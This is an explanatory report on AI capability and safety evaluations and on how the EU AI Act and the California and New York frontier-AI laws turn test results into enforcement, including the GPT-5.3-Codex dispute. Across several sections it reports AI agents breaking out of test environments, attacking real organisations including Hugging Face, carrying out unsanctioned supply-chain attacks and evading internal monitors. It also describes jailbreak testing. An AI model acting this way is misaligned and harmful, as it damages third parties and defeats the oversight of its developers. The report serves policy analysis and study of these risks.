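# How AI capability evaluations support regulatory enforcement and public trust in developers

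## What capability evaluations are and what they are used for

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do when testers bring out its abilities as fully as they can. Regulators are most concerned about abilities that could cause serious harm, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI developers, government bodies and private evaluators all run these tests. Regulators use the results to decide which rules apply to a model, to check compliance and to build cases against companies that break the rules. Developers use them to persuade customers, governments and the public that they can be trusted.

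### Origins

Before 2023, safety testing of AI models dealt mostly with faults such as racial bias, toxic language and false statements. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed extending this testing to harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies whose models they wanted tested. They pointed out that safety rules for food, drugs, cars and airliners all depend on tools for assessing new products. They wanted AI developers to test their models during training, before release and afterwards, with outside auditors checking the work.

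The US government took up AI evaluation as part of its work on accountability. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, invited comments on how to give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are legal, safe and effective. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) called this "assurance". After receiving more than 1,400 comments, NTIA published its *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), which described accountability as a chain in which information about a system makes independent evaluation possible and evaluation leads to consequences such as liability or regulation. Several business groups opposed compulsory evaluation, arguing that accepted standards did not yet exist and that audits were expensive; one estimate in NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) was hundreds of thousands of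 dollars. NTIA thought the costs manageable and recommended requiring independent evaluation of high-risk systems where needed.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Shevlane and colleagues distinguished whether a model has a dangerous ability from whether it tends to use that ability harmfully. Evaluators also test whether the protections around a model stop people from misusing it. Tests of recent OpenAI models include an example of each kind.

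On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a capability evaluation that used a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to obtain an administrator's password data from the research division. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI switched off the models' cyber protections for the test, because these can hide an ability that a determined attacker might still reach.

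Success in such a test is more informative than failure. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it on a given occasion). A failure may mean that Sol lacks the skill or that AISI's set-up did not bring it out. Elicitation is the effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability, through better prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training.

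A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do unprompted, rather than what it can do. OpenAI built one after an incident in which AI agents working on a cyber test broke into another organisation's systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how testers gave models the hardest tasks from that test and, as bait, security infrastructure that they could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted this infrastructure in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Four weeks later AISI published a different propensity evaluation, in which Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software it relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The two findings are compatible because the simulated situations differed, but together they are a good reason not to generalise from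 either.

Measuring propensities also requires different statistics, because success on an ordinary test rises with ability, whereas an assistant can be either too cautious or too reckless for a task. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) adapts the standard mathematics of ability testing to this problem. In a follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), each test item has a lower and an upper bound, and researchers estimate a model's tendency from how its answers fit those intervals.

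A safeguard evaluation tests whether the protections around a model prevent misuse of its abilities. OpenAI tested Astra and Sol with a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful cyber requests and Sol refused 59%. An attacker who can keep trying has a better chance of success. If each attempt were independent, a model that refuses 91.5% of the time would have only about a 41% chance of refusing ten in a row. For attackers who adapt over several turns, OpenAI uses a stricter standard, under which the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in every attempt.

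Capability results come first in practice because they determine how much depends on a model's safeguards and propensities. Shevlane and colleagues suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it behaves badly. Its developer would then need very strong evidence on safeguards and propensities before releasing it.

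The kinds of evaluation can also overlap, because a test of skill can produce evidence about behaviour that nobody set out to collect. In one AISI capability test, staff ran a cyber challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5.

### Test formats

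Question sets take the fewest resources of any evaluation format. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes the institute's procedure. Domain experts write a marking guide, the model answers the questions, and a second language model marks the answers after staff have compared its marking with that of human experts. Evaluators can test a model broadly this way in a few days. But a model that can describe an attack may not be able to carry one out, and AISI advised against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

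An automated agent task comes closer to the real activity. Testers give the model a goal and a set of tools, and run it inside software called scaffolding, which feeds it prompts and handles errors. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for instance, they hide a piece of text in a computer system, and a program records a success if the model finds it. Zero Energy is a much larger exercise of the same kind. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The exercise was still not fully realistic, because the network had no human defenders and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended.

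In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries. They may work through the defined steps of a particular crime, or start with a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. They can follow up on a surprising answer, which is not possible with a fixed test. But their time is expensive, and AISI usually tries each scenario only once. The outcome also depends on who is on the team, how many rounds they get and which tools the model has. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low.

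Human uplift studies measure how much difference a model makes to a person who wants to do harm, which none of the methods above do. They compare people who have the AI model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Participants do harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) traces how researchers working on chemical and biological weapons have moved from loose demonstrations to randomised controlled trials. These trials are too slow to run for every ability of concern, so AISI uses them partly to learn what score on a quicker test should cause concern.

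AISI's 2024 plan ordered the evaluation formats from least to most effort. Automated tests came first. A worrying result would lead to one or two weeks of manual elicitation and some red-teaming, then, if necessary, to several weeks of full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study. The first stage is the weak point, because if a quick test misses an ability, evaluators have less reason to look harder. AISI listed this among its open questions.

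### From a stated risk to a consequence

An invented example shows how a test result leads to a decision. Suppose that a developer is about to release a new model.

1. The developer states a risk: a criminal with no training in hacking could use the model to break into a small hospital's network and lock its records for ransom.
2. It designs a test. Staff build 20 simulated hospital networks with ordinary defences, switch off the model's protections, and give it standard tools and five hours per network to reach the patient records without human help.
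3. The test yields a score. The model reaches the records in 13 networks out of 20.
4. The developer makes a judgement about the model. It had decided beforehand that 10 successes or more would mean that the model can break into small organisations' networks on its own, so it concludes that the model has this ability.
5. A consequence follows. The developer's own policy forbids release until the protections against misuse have passed a safeguard evaluation, and if a law covers the case, the developer must also inform a regulator.

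The judgement extends a score from 20 simulated networks to thousands of real ones, and most disputes over evaluations are about whether that kind of step is justified. Real hospitals have staff who might notice an intruder, and many have older and weaker software than any simulation. The sample is also small. Even if the 20 networks were a fair random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 43% to 82%, which includes values both above and below the developer's threshold.

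A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a law or a developer's own policy requires further steps. AISI says it aims to define in advance which results count as crossing a threshold. Otherwise, the developer in the example could see the result of 13 first and then set the threshold at 15 to avoid those steps.

### The parties and their documents

The developer knows the model best and has the most access to it. An outside evaluator, which may be a government body like AISI or a private organisation, repeats or extends the developer's tests. The terms of its access and payment affect how independent it can be. The regulator decides whether the developer has met its legal duties. The public, including customers and journalists, mostly sees what the others choose to publish.

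Much of what they see comes in two documents. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has thresholds called High and Critical. OpenAI commits to sufficiently reducing the risks of a High model before releasing it, and to having safeguards in place during development as well if a model is Critical. One way for a model to reach Critical in cyber security is to be able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, and restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small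 group of testers. According to A News, AISI's researchers said that the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's classification.

OpenAI still judges for itself whether its models reach its thresholds. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company can also rewrite the policy. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that it was doing so after Astra had come near the Critical threshold. Some of this freedom is narrowing as laws take effect. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match legal requirements in California and the European Union.

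A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its test results and safety measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks, behaviour in simulated workplaces and the company's internal use of the model, among other topics. It includes unwelcome findings, such as that Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instruct it to. Since publication, OpenAI has corrected scores on a health test that it had run with the wrong settings, and added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. A reader who relied on the first version would have had some wrong scores, though the error is recorded in the published change log.

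### Evidence for enforcement and evidence for trust

Evaluations can serve both regulators and developers, though the two uses place different requirements on the evidence. NTIA's *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) argues that better evaluations would help build the records needed to enforce the law, and quotes a comment that sound methods can "help regulators verify safety and help AI developers build trust with other stakeholders".

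If the developer in the hospital example releases its model without the promised protections and a regulator brings a case, the company will have the money and expertise to challenge the evaluation. Its lawyers will argue that the simulated networks were unrealistic, that the five-hour limit was arbitrary, or that the testers used a different version of the model. To answer these objections, the regulator needs the complete logs, the scoring rules, proof of which version the testers used, and someone who can explain all of it under questioning.

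Few members of the public will ever read an evaluation log, so they have to judge the source when deciding whether to trust a result. That judgment depends on whether the evaluator had a stake in the outcome, whether it would have published a bad result, and whether the developer could have chosen only the flattering tests.

A result can meet one of these demands but not the other. Imagine that an outside evaluator repeats the hospital test with one cheap extra tool, and the model now gets into 18 networks out of 20. Publishing the details would give criminals the method, so the evaluator gives its full record only to the regulator. The regulator then has strong evidence it can act on, but the public learns nothing and cannot tell a confidential finding from no finding. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, AISI explained that it could not release all its results because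 they often contain sensitive material, though they still gave governments a basis for deciding whether to intervene.

The opposite failure would be for the developer to publish a one-page summary that says a respected evaluator has tested its model but leaves out the score. Many readers would find this reassuring without having good grounds for confidence, and a regulator could not build a case on it. AISI has tried to prevent this use of its name by stating that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses the safety of a model. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues listed overtrust among the limitations of evaluation. They warned that people might trust test results so much that developers release risky models under a false sense of security.

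## Laws that attach duties to evaluation results

A law can use evaluations to decide which models it covers, require developers to run tests, require them to disclose the results, or hold them to their own safety frameworks. The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on the first two approaches, and state laws in California and New York on the last two. These differences matter most when a regulator suspects a breach, because they affect what it has to prove.

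### What the regulator must prove

If a law's coverage depends on what a model can do, the regulator has to prove the model's abilities before it can enforce anything else. The developer in the hospital example could dispute every feature of the simulated networks to argue that the law did not apply to it. Legislators have mostly avoided this dispute by basing coverage on the amount of computing power used in training instead. A developer can estimate that figure before training starts, and a regulator can check it against records.

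A duty to run tests is easy to enforce against a developer that ran none, but much harder to enforce against one that tested badly, because the regulator must show that the tests fell below some legal standard. If the law requires only that developers evaluate their models for cyber risk, a company that tested its model for ten minutes on a single simulated network can fairly argue that it complied.

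Disclosure rules usually list what a developer must publish, so anyone can spot an omission by comparing the publication with the list. A false statement is harder to detect because the regulator needs the unpublished results to show that the public account misrepresents them. The regulator usually must also show that the misstatement was material, meaning important enough to matter.

When a law holds a developer to its own framework, the regulator has to establish what the framework required and what the developer did, but not that the model was dangerous. The hospital developer would be in breach if it skipped the safeguard evaluation it had promised, even if ten successes was a foolish threshold. But because the developer wrote the rule, it can argue about what the rule meant.

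### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. Under Article 51, such a model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools such as benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps).

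Because of this presumption, the European Commission only has to show that a model exceeds the threshold, and a developer that wants to avoid the classification has to show that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but it then has to make the case from the model's capabilities. Few other governments have a similar system. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found 17 jurisdictions with a legal or policy definition of general-purpose AI or a close equivalent. In 15 of them, a model is covered if it fits a written description or produces a certain kind of content. Only the EU and South Korea add a numerical threshold and a power to designate.

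Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using standardised protocols, a phrase that still lacks an agreed technical meaning. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. The Commission could prove a breach fairly easily if a provider had no record of any such evaluation. If the provider had done some testing, the Commission would need experts to say what adequate testing looked like at the time. It also cannot always rely on an outsider's check, because the Act does not require third-party evaluation.

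The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, fills in much of the detail. Its chapter on safety and security lists risks that a provider should consider, including major accidents, loss of control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In some circumstances it requires a provider not to proceed with a model. The Code is also one of only two documents in Schwab and colleagues' collection that call for human uplift testing.

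OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to address the Code, illustrates how much the Code adds to Article 55. It has risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sections on deciding whether a risk is acceptable, reporting on models and taking advice from external experts. A regulator can check each of these steps separately, which it could not do if the law only required developers to evaluate their models.

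The Code is voluntary, however. Providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, but following it does not create a legal presumption that they have complied. Only a harmonised standard (a technical standard that the EU has formally recognised) creates that presumption, and none yet exists for general-purpose models. As Schwab and colleagues point out, a recent amendment removed the Commission's power to extend a code to the whole industry. A company that has not signed must demonstrate compliance in some other way to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models and can investigate and fine their providers.

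Researchers disagree about whether the Code will change practice outside Europe. Some argue that signatories will follow it everywhere, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and building a different model for each market would be expensive. Others argue that compliance is mostly documentation, so a company can sell the same model everywhere while giving European regulators a full set of documents and everyone else the minimum. This second argument seems stronger for evaluation reports, which companies can easily withhold, but the first is more convincing where a test leads to a change in the model.

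### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. This threshold is ten times the EU figure, and it is a fixed definition rather than a presumption. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would fall outside California's definition, regardless of its evaluation results. Most of the Act's duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

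From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the definitions cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Both considerations favour definitions based on computing power over those based on capability, because nobody can evaluate a model before it exists.

The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

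SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, several of which concern evaluation: how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, how the results determine its safeguards, how it reviews the results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it uses outside evaluators. The law does not name any test or set any threshold, so the hospital developer could lawfully require action after ten successful break-ins or after 19.

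Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a developer must also publish a transparency report. Every frontier developer must disclose basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on it. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must explain the redactions where they safely can and keep the full version for five years. A separate summary of risks from the company's internal use of its models goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and is exempt from public-records requests.

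SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bars large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state would therefore have to show more than an honest mistake in a score to win a case over a misleading system card.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. It applies only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers have some of the duties but do not face this penalty for ignoring them. For a company just over the revenue threshold for large developers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The total could be higher if a court found many violations, but the law has no rule for counting them when, for example, a company uses a model for months without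 a required safeguard.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York has adopted a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, Hochul signed a final version on 27 March 2026 that used California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, a date that National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* still gave in late November 2026. The amended text in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats much of SB 53 word for word, with these main differences:

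| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each topic |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
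| Registration | None | Large developers must file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years |
| Body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

A framework written in generalities might satisfy California, but New York's Attorney General could treat it as a violation of the "in detail" requirement without having to prove anything about a model. The new office can also write rules, including additional reporting requirements, so it could ask for more evidence about evaluations without another law. A state research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. As in California, though, the statute lets developers choose the tests and thresholds.

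### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

An allegation against OpenAI in February 2026 showed how difficult it can be to enforce rules that a company has written for itself. On 5 February, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) for a new coding model, the first it had released with a High rating for cyber security under its *Preparedness Framework*. A High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

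The High rating followed from three capability evaluations. The first was a set of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. The second, CVE-Bench, tested whether the model could consistently find and exploit real flaws in web applications, and the third, Cyber Range, tested whether it could carry out complete attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex met OpenAI's thresholds on all three, which no earlier model had done. It scored 90% on CVE-Bench and completed 80% of the Cyber Range scenarios, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, completed 53%. OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model had High capability, though it did not consider the results proof.

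The dispute was over what else the rating required. The *Preparedness Framework* called for safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions, when OpenAI used certain models on a large scale internally. Without them, a model with strong hacking skills might be able to sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of going ahead without these safeguards. The group argued that this was illegal because SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow its framework.

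OpenAI had already set out its position in the system card. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and accepted that readers could take it to require the safeguards for any internal deployment of a model rated High for cyber security. It said it had meant to require them only when this level of cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. OpenAI also told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

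On the Midas Project's reading, the Attorney General would have a fairly simple case. OpenAI had published the rating itself, so the main remaining question would be whether the safeguards were in place. OpenAI had nearly conceded that they were not. Its monitoring of internal use was asynchronous, so it did not block actions as they happened, and the company acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment.

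OpenAI's reading would also require the Attorney General to prove that the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust evaluation of that ability and no firm threshold for it. It relied on substitute tests, such as the TerminalBench benchmark, and on its own experts' judgement.

The available evidence on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy was mixed. OpenAI wrote in the system card that the Cyber Range results suggested improved "long-horizon autonomy". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, observed the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. But GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it.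 A court could hardly have settled the question from these results, because OpenAI had never stated what result would count as long-range autonomy.

Ambiguity in the *Preparedness Framework* would help OpenAI more against a charge of making misleading statements than against a charge of failing to follow the framework. SB 53 has a good-faith exception only for the first, so a reasonable misunderstanding of the framework could excuse what the company wrote about its compliance. On the second charge, a court would have to decide what the framework's wording required, and the Attorney General would also need to show that it was the document OpenAI had adopted to meet its duties under SB 53.

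OpenAI's interpretation has some logic, since a model that cannot work alone for long would struggle to carry out the sabotage that the safeguards are meant to stop. But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and saw no ambiguity. The timing also counts against OpenAI. The Midas Project argued that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. That would have been easy, because SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

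That freedom is the main weakness of a law that relies on a company's own text. A breach is harder for the Attorney General to prove when the commitment is vague, so a developer's lawyers have good reason to prefer vague wording. The law does still help outsiders identify possible violations. The Midas Project could make its allegation only because OpenAI had published both the rule and the rating, and SB 53 now requires every large developer to publish this kind of information.

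California's Attorney General would not tell Nolan whether an investigation was under way, and no penalty or ruling on the allegation appears to have followed. After OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether the misalignment safeguards were properly in place.

In September the Midas Project made a broader accusation, this time about the *Frontier Governance Framework*. *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, published by the Romanian outlet Capital, reports that OpenAI had committed in it to placing each new model in one of three tiers for each of four kinds of risk. The group found no such tiers in the system cards for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI denied any breach and said that the *Preparedness Framework*, under which it had assessed both models,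 remained the basis of its approach. According to the Midas Project, that framework has no separate category for loss of control, so a rating under it cannot fully replace the missing tiers. This allegation is easier to check than the one in February because readers can look for the tiers in the system cards. But if OpenAI had promised only to assign the tiers and not to publish them, the Attorney General would need the company's internal records to prove a breach.

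California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the attack fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack caused nothing on that scale. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke a general law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Those remedies go well beyond a penalty of $1 million per violation.

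### Evaluation duties in twenty jurisdictions

Binding evaluation duties are rare outside the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. An August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues covers 19 other governments and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer by SB 53's measure of computing power. The researchers searched official sources in June and July 2026 and accepted only primary texts, including statutes, guidance, national strategies and draft bills. They used an eight-step test to decide whether each document dealt with general-purpose AI, and 101 passed. They then recorded the relevant provisions section by section. A provision counted under evaluation and verification only if it directed an identified actor to measure or check something specific. The researchers recorded a gap only after completing the search, and experts on each jurisdiction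 reviewed the findings.

The paper identifies 136 evaluation provisions in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions. Only six, or about 4%, are in binding law, and two of those, Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 Framework Act, require the model's developer to evaluate it. The paper is inconsistent about Korea, since its abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would add such duties, but none has passed.

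Ninety of the 136 provisions, about two-thirds, provide for companies and agencies to assess their own work, and 30 allow an independent third party to do it. Some provisions allow either, so the two groups overlap. Governments have often borrowed the independent checks from another field. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, asks financial firms to have qualified outsiders review the cyber security of their AI suppliers each year, much as it would for any other supplier.

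Even the provisions that name a kind of test rarely define a passing result. Safety testing is the most common kind, named in 21 provisions, most of which don't specify the benchmark, the threshold or the conditions for failure.

Some of these figures need careful reading because the researchers created one record for each section of a document, so a long guideline can contribute many provisions and a powerful statute only one. They chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the proportions do not describe the whole world, and they used AI models to help extract much of the material. They also studied only texts, not behaviour. An expert on Japan told them that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a count of binding laws probably understates the pressure on some developers.

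Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The UK's AISI, which ran the Zero Energy tests on GPT-6 Astra, has no statutory mandate. It tests the models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot require changes to them.

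## How regulators obtain evaluation evidence and use it in a case

A European Union regulator that doubts a developer's test results can demand the records behind them, test the model itself, order changes and impose a fine. California has had to rely on subpoenas and on general laws about business conduct and public nuisance. Both are now looking into events in the summer of 2026, when models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems.

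### Requests for information

The European Commission usually begins with a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. According to Mondaq, such a request is legally binding. The Commission can ask for any material needed to show whether a provider complies with Article 53, which covers documentation and copyright, or with the duty in Article 55 to evaluate models with systemic risk. It must state the request's legal basis and purpose, list the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

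If the hospital developer sold its model in Europe, the AI Office could use such a request to get the test records it would need in a later dispute. But it could only get records that already exist. If the developer gave its model poor tools or stopped each run after an hour, the Office could learn from complete and accurate records that the testing was poor, but it still wouldn't know what the model can do.

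The Commission sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began. One set covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

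The AI Act does not require external evaluations, so a provider asked about them can answer that it has none without admitting a breach. The Commission still learns which companies rely entirely on their own testing, and it can consider that when deciding which models to test itself.

### The Commission's own evaluation

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model for compliance if the information it has gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The AI Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Commission. It can do so even if the provider's paperwork is in order. In both cases the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Before requesting access to the model, it may open a "structured dialogue"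 with the provider about internal tests and safeguards.

Article 92 describes access only briefly. It mentions application programming interfaces (APIs), through which software sends requests to a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force in August, gives the details. The Commission may ask for access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves), and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for the means to inspect and alter the system while it runs. It may ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and for more than that.

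AISI, which depends on developers' cooperation, ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber protections switched off. The Commission could now insist on the same conditions. If its testers had the weights, they could also train the model further, which is one of the more powerful ways to elicit its capabilities.

The Commission can also set minimum standards for speed and capacity. These matter in long evaluations, where a slow connection or a low limit on requests could make a capable model run out of time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy, for example, lasted more than 15 hours. The regulation forbids providers from imposing technical constraints that materially impede an evaluation.

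The Commission may also require a provider to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. A provider that could read the testers' prompts would learn what they were looking for, and could prepare its defence in advance or train its next model to do well on the same tasks. But without the provider's logs, the Commission's own may be the only detailed record of what happened. If they are incomplete, the provider can fairly complain that nobody can check the result.

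The AI Office can appoint independent experts to run the tests on its behalf. It can appoint them from a standing list, through an open call or an ordinary procurement procedure, or directly from the scientific panel. In judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether the expert has worked for the Commission before. Each expert must declare any interests and maintain proper information security.

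None of these connections automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict ban would leave few candidates, because companies that have experience testing advanced models often gained it by working for the developers. Irregular, for example, tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI and has been a testing partner of Anthropic. A provider can object to an appointment, but the objection ends the appointment only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the legal criteria. Providers therefore cannot easily use such objections to delay a test, but they are likely to raise the same doubts when they dispute the findings.

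### Orders, fines and the right to reply

Under Article 93, the Commission can require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. It can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. A provider may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

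A capability evaluation is more directly useful for an order of this kind than for a fine, because an order deals with what a model might do next and a test provides evidence of that. To impose a fine under Article 101, the Commission must establish that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. If its experts got the hospital model into 18 networks where the developer's staff had managed 13, the Commission would have a good reason to demand stronger protections, but it would not have proved negligence unless a competent developer should have found the higher figure too.

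Where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission may order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning evidence that would establish the breach unless the provider rebuts it. A quick test with a small sample, too weak to support a fine, might be enough to delay a release for a few weeks while the AI Office runs a better test.

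Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the higher amount applies. The maximum is therefore €15 million for companies with a turnover of up to €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, that is 7.5% of turnover. At a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The actual amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

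The same maximum applies to a provider that ignores a request for information, answers it misleadingly or obstructs an evaluation. The Act sets a lower maximum fine, €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, for providers of AI systems (the products built on models) that give authorities misleading information. The stricter rule for models is sensible because a developer that expected its model to do badly in the Commission's tests would have good reason to refuse access if the fine for refusing were much lower than the fine for a breach.

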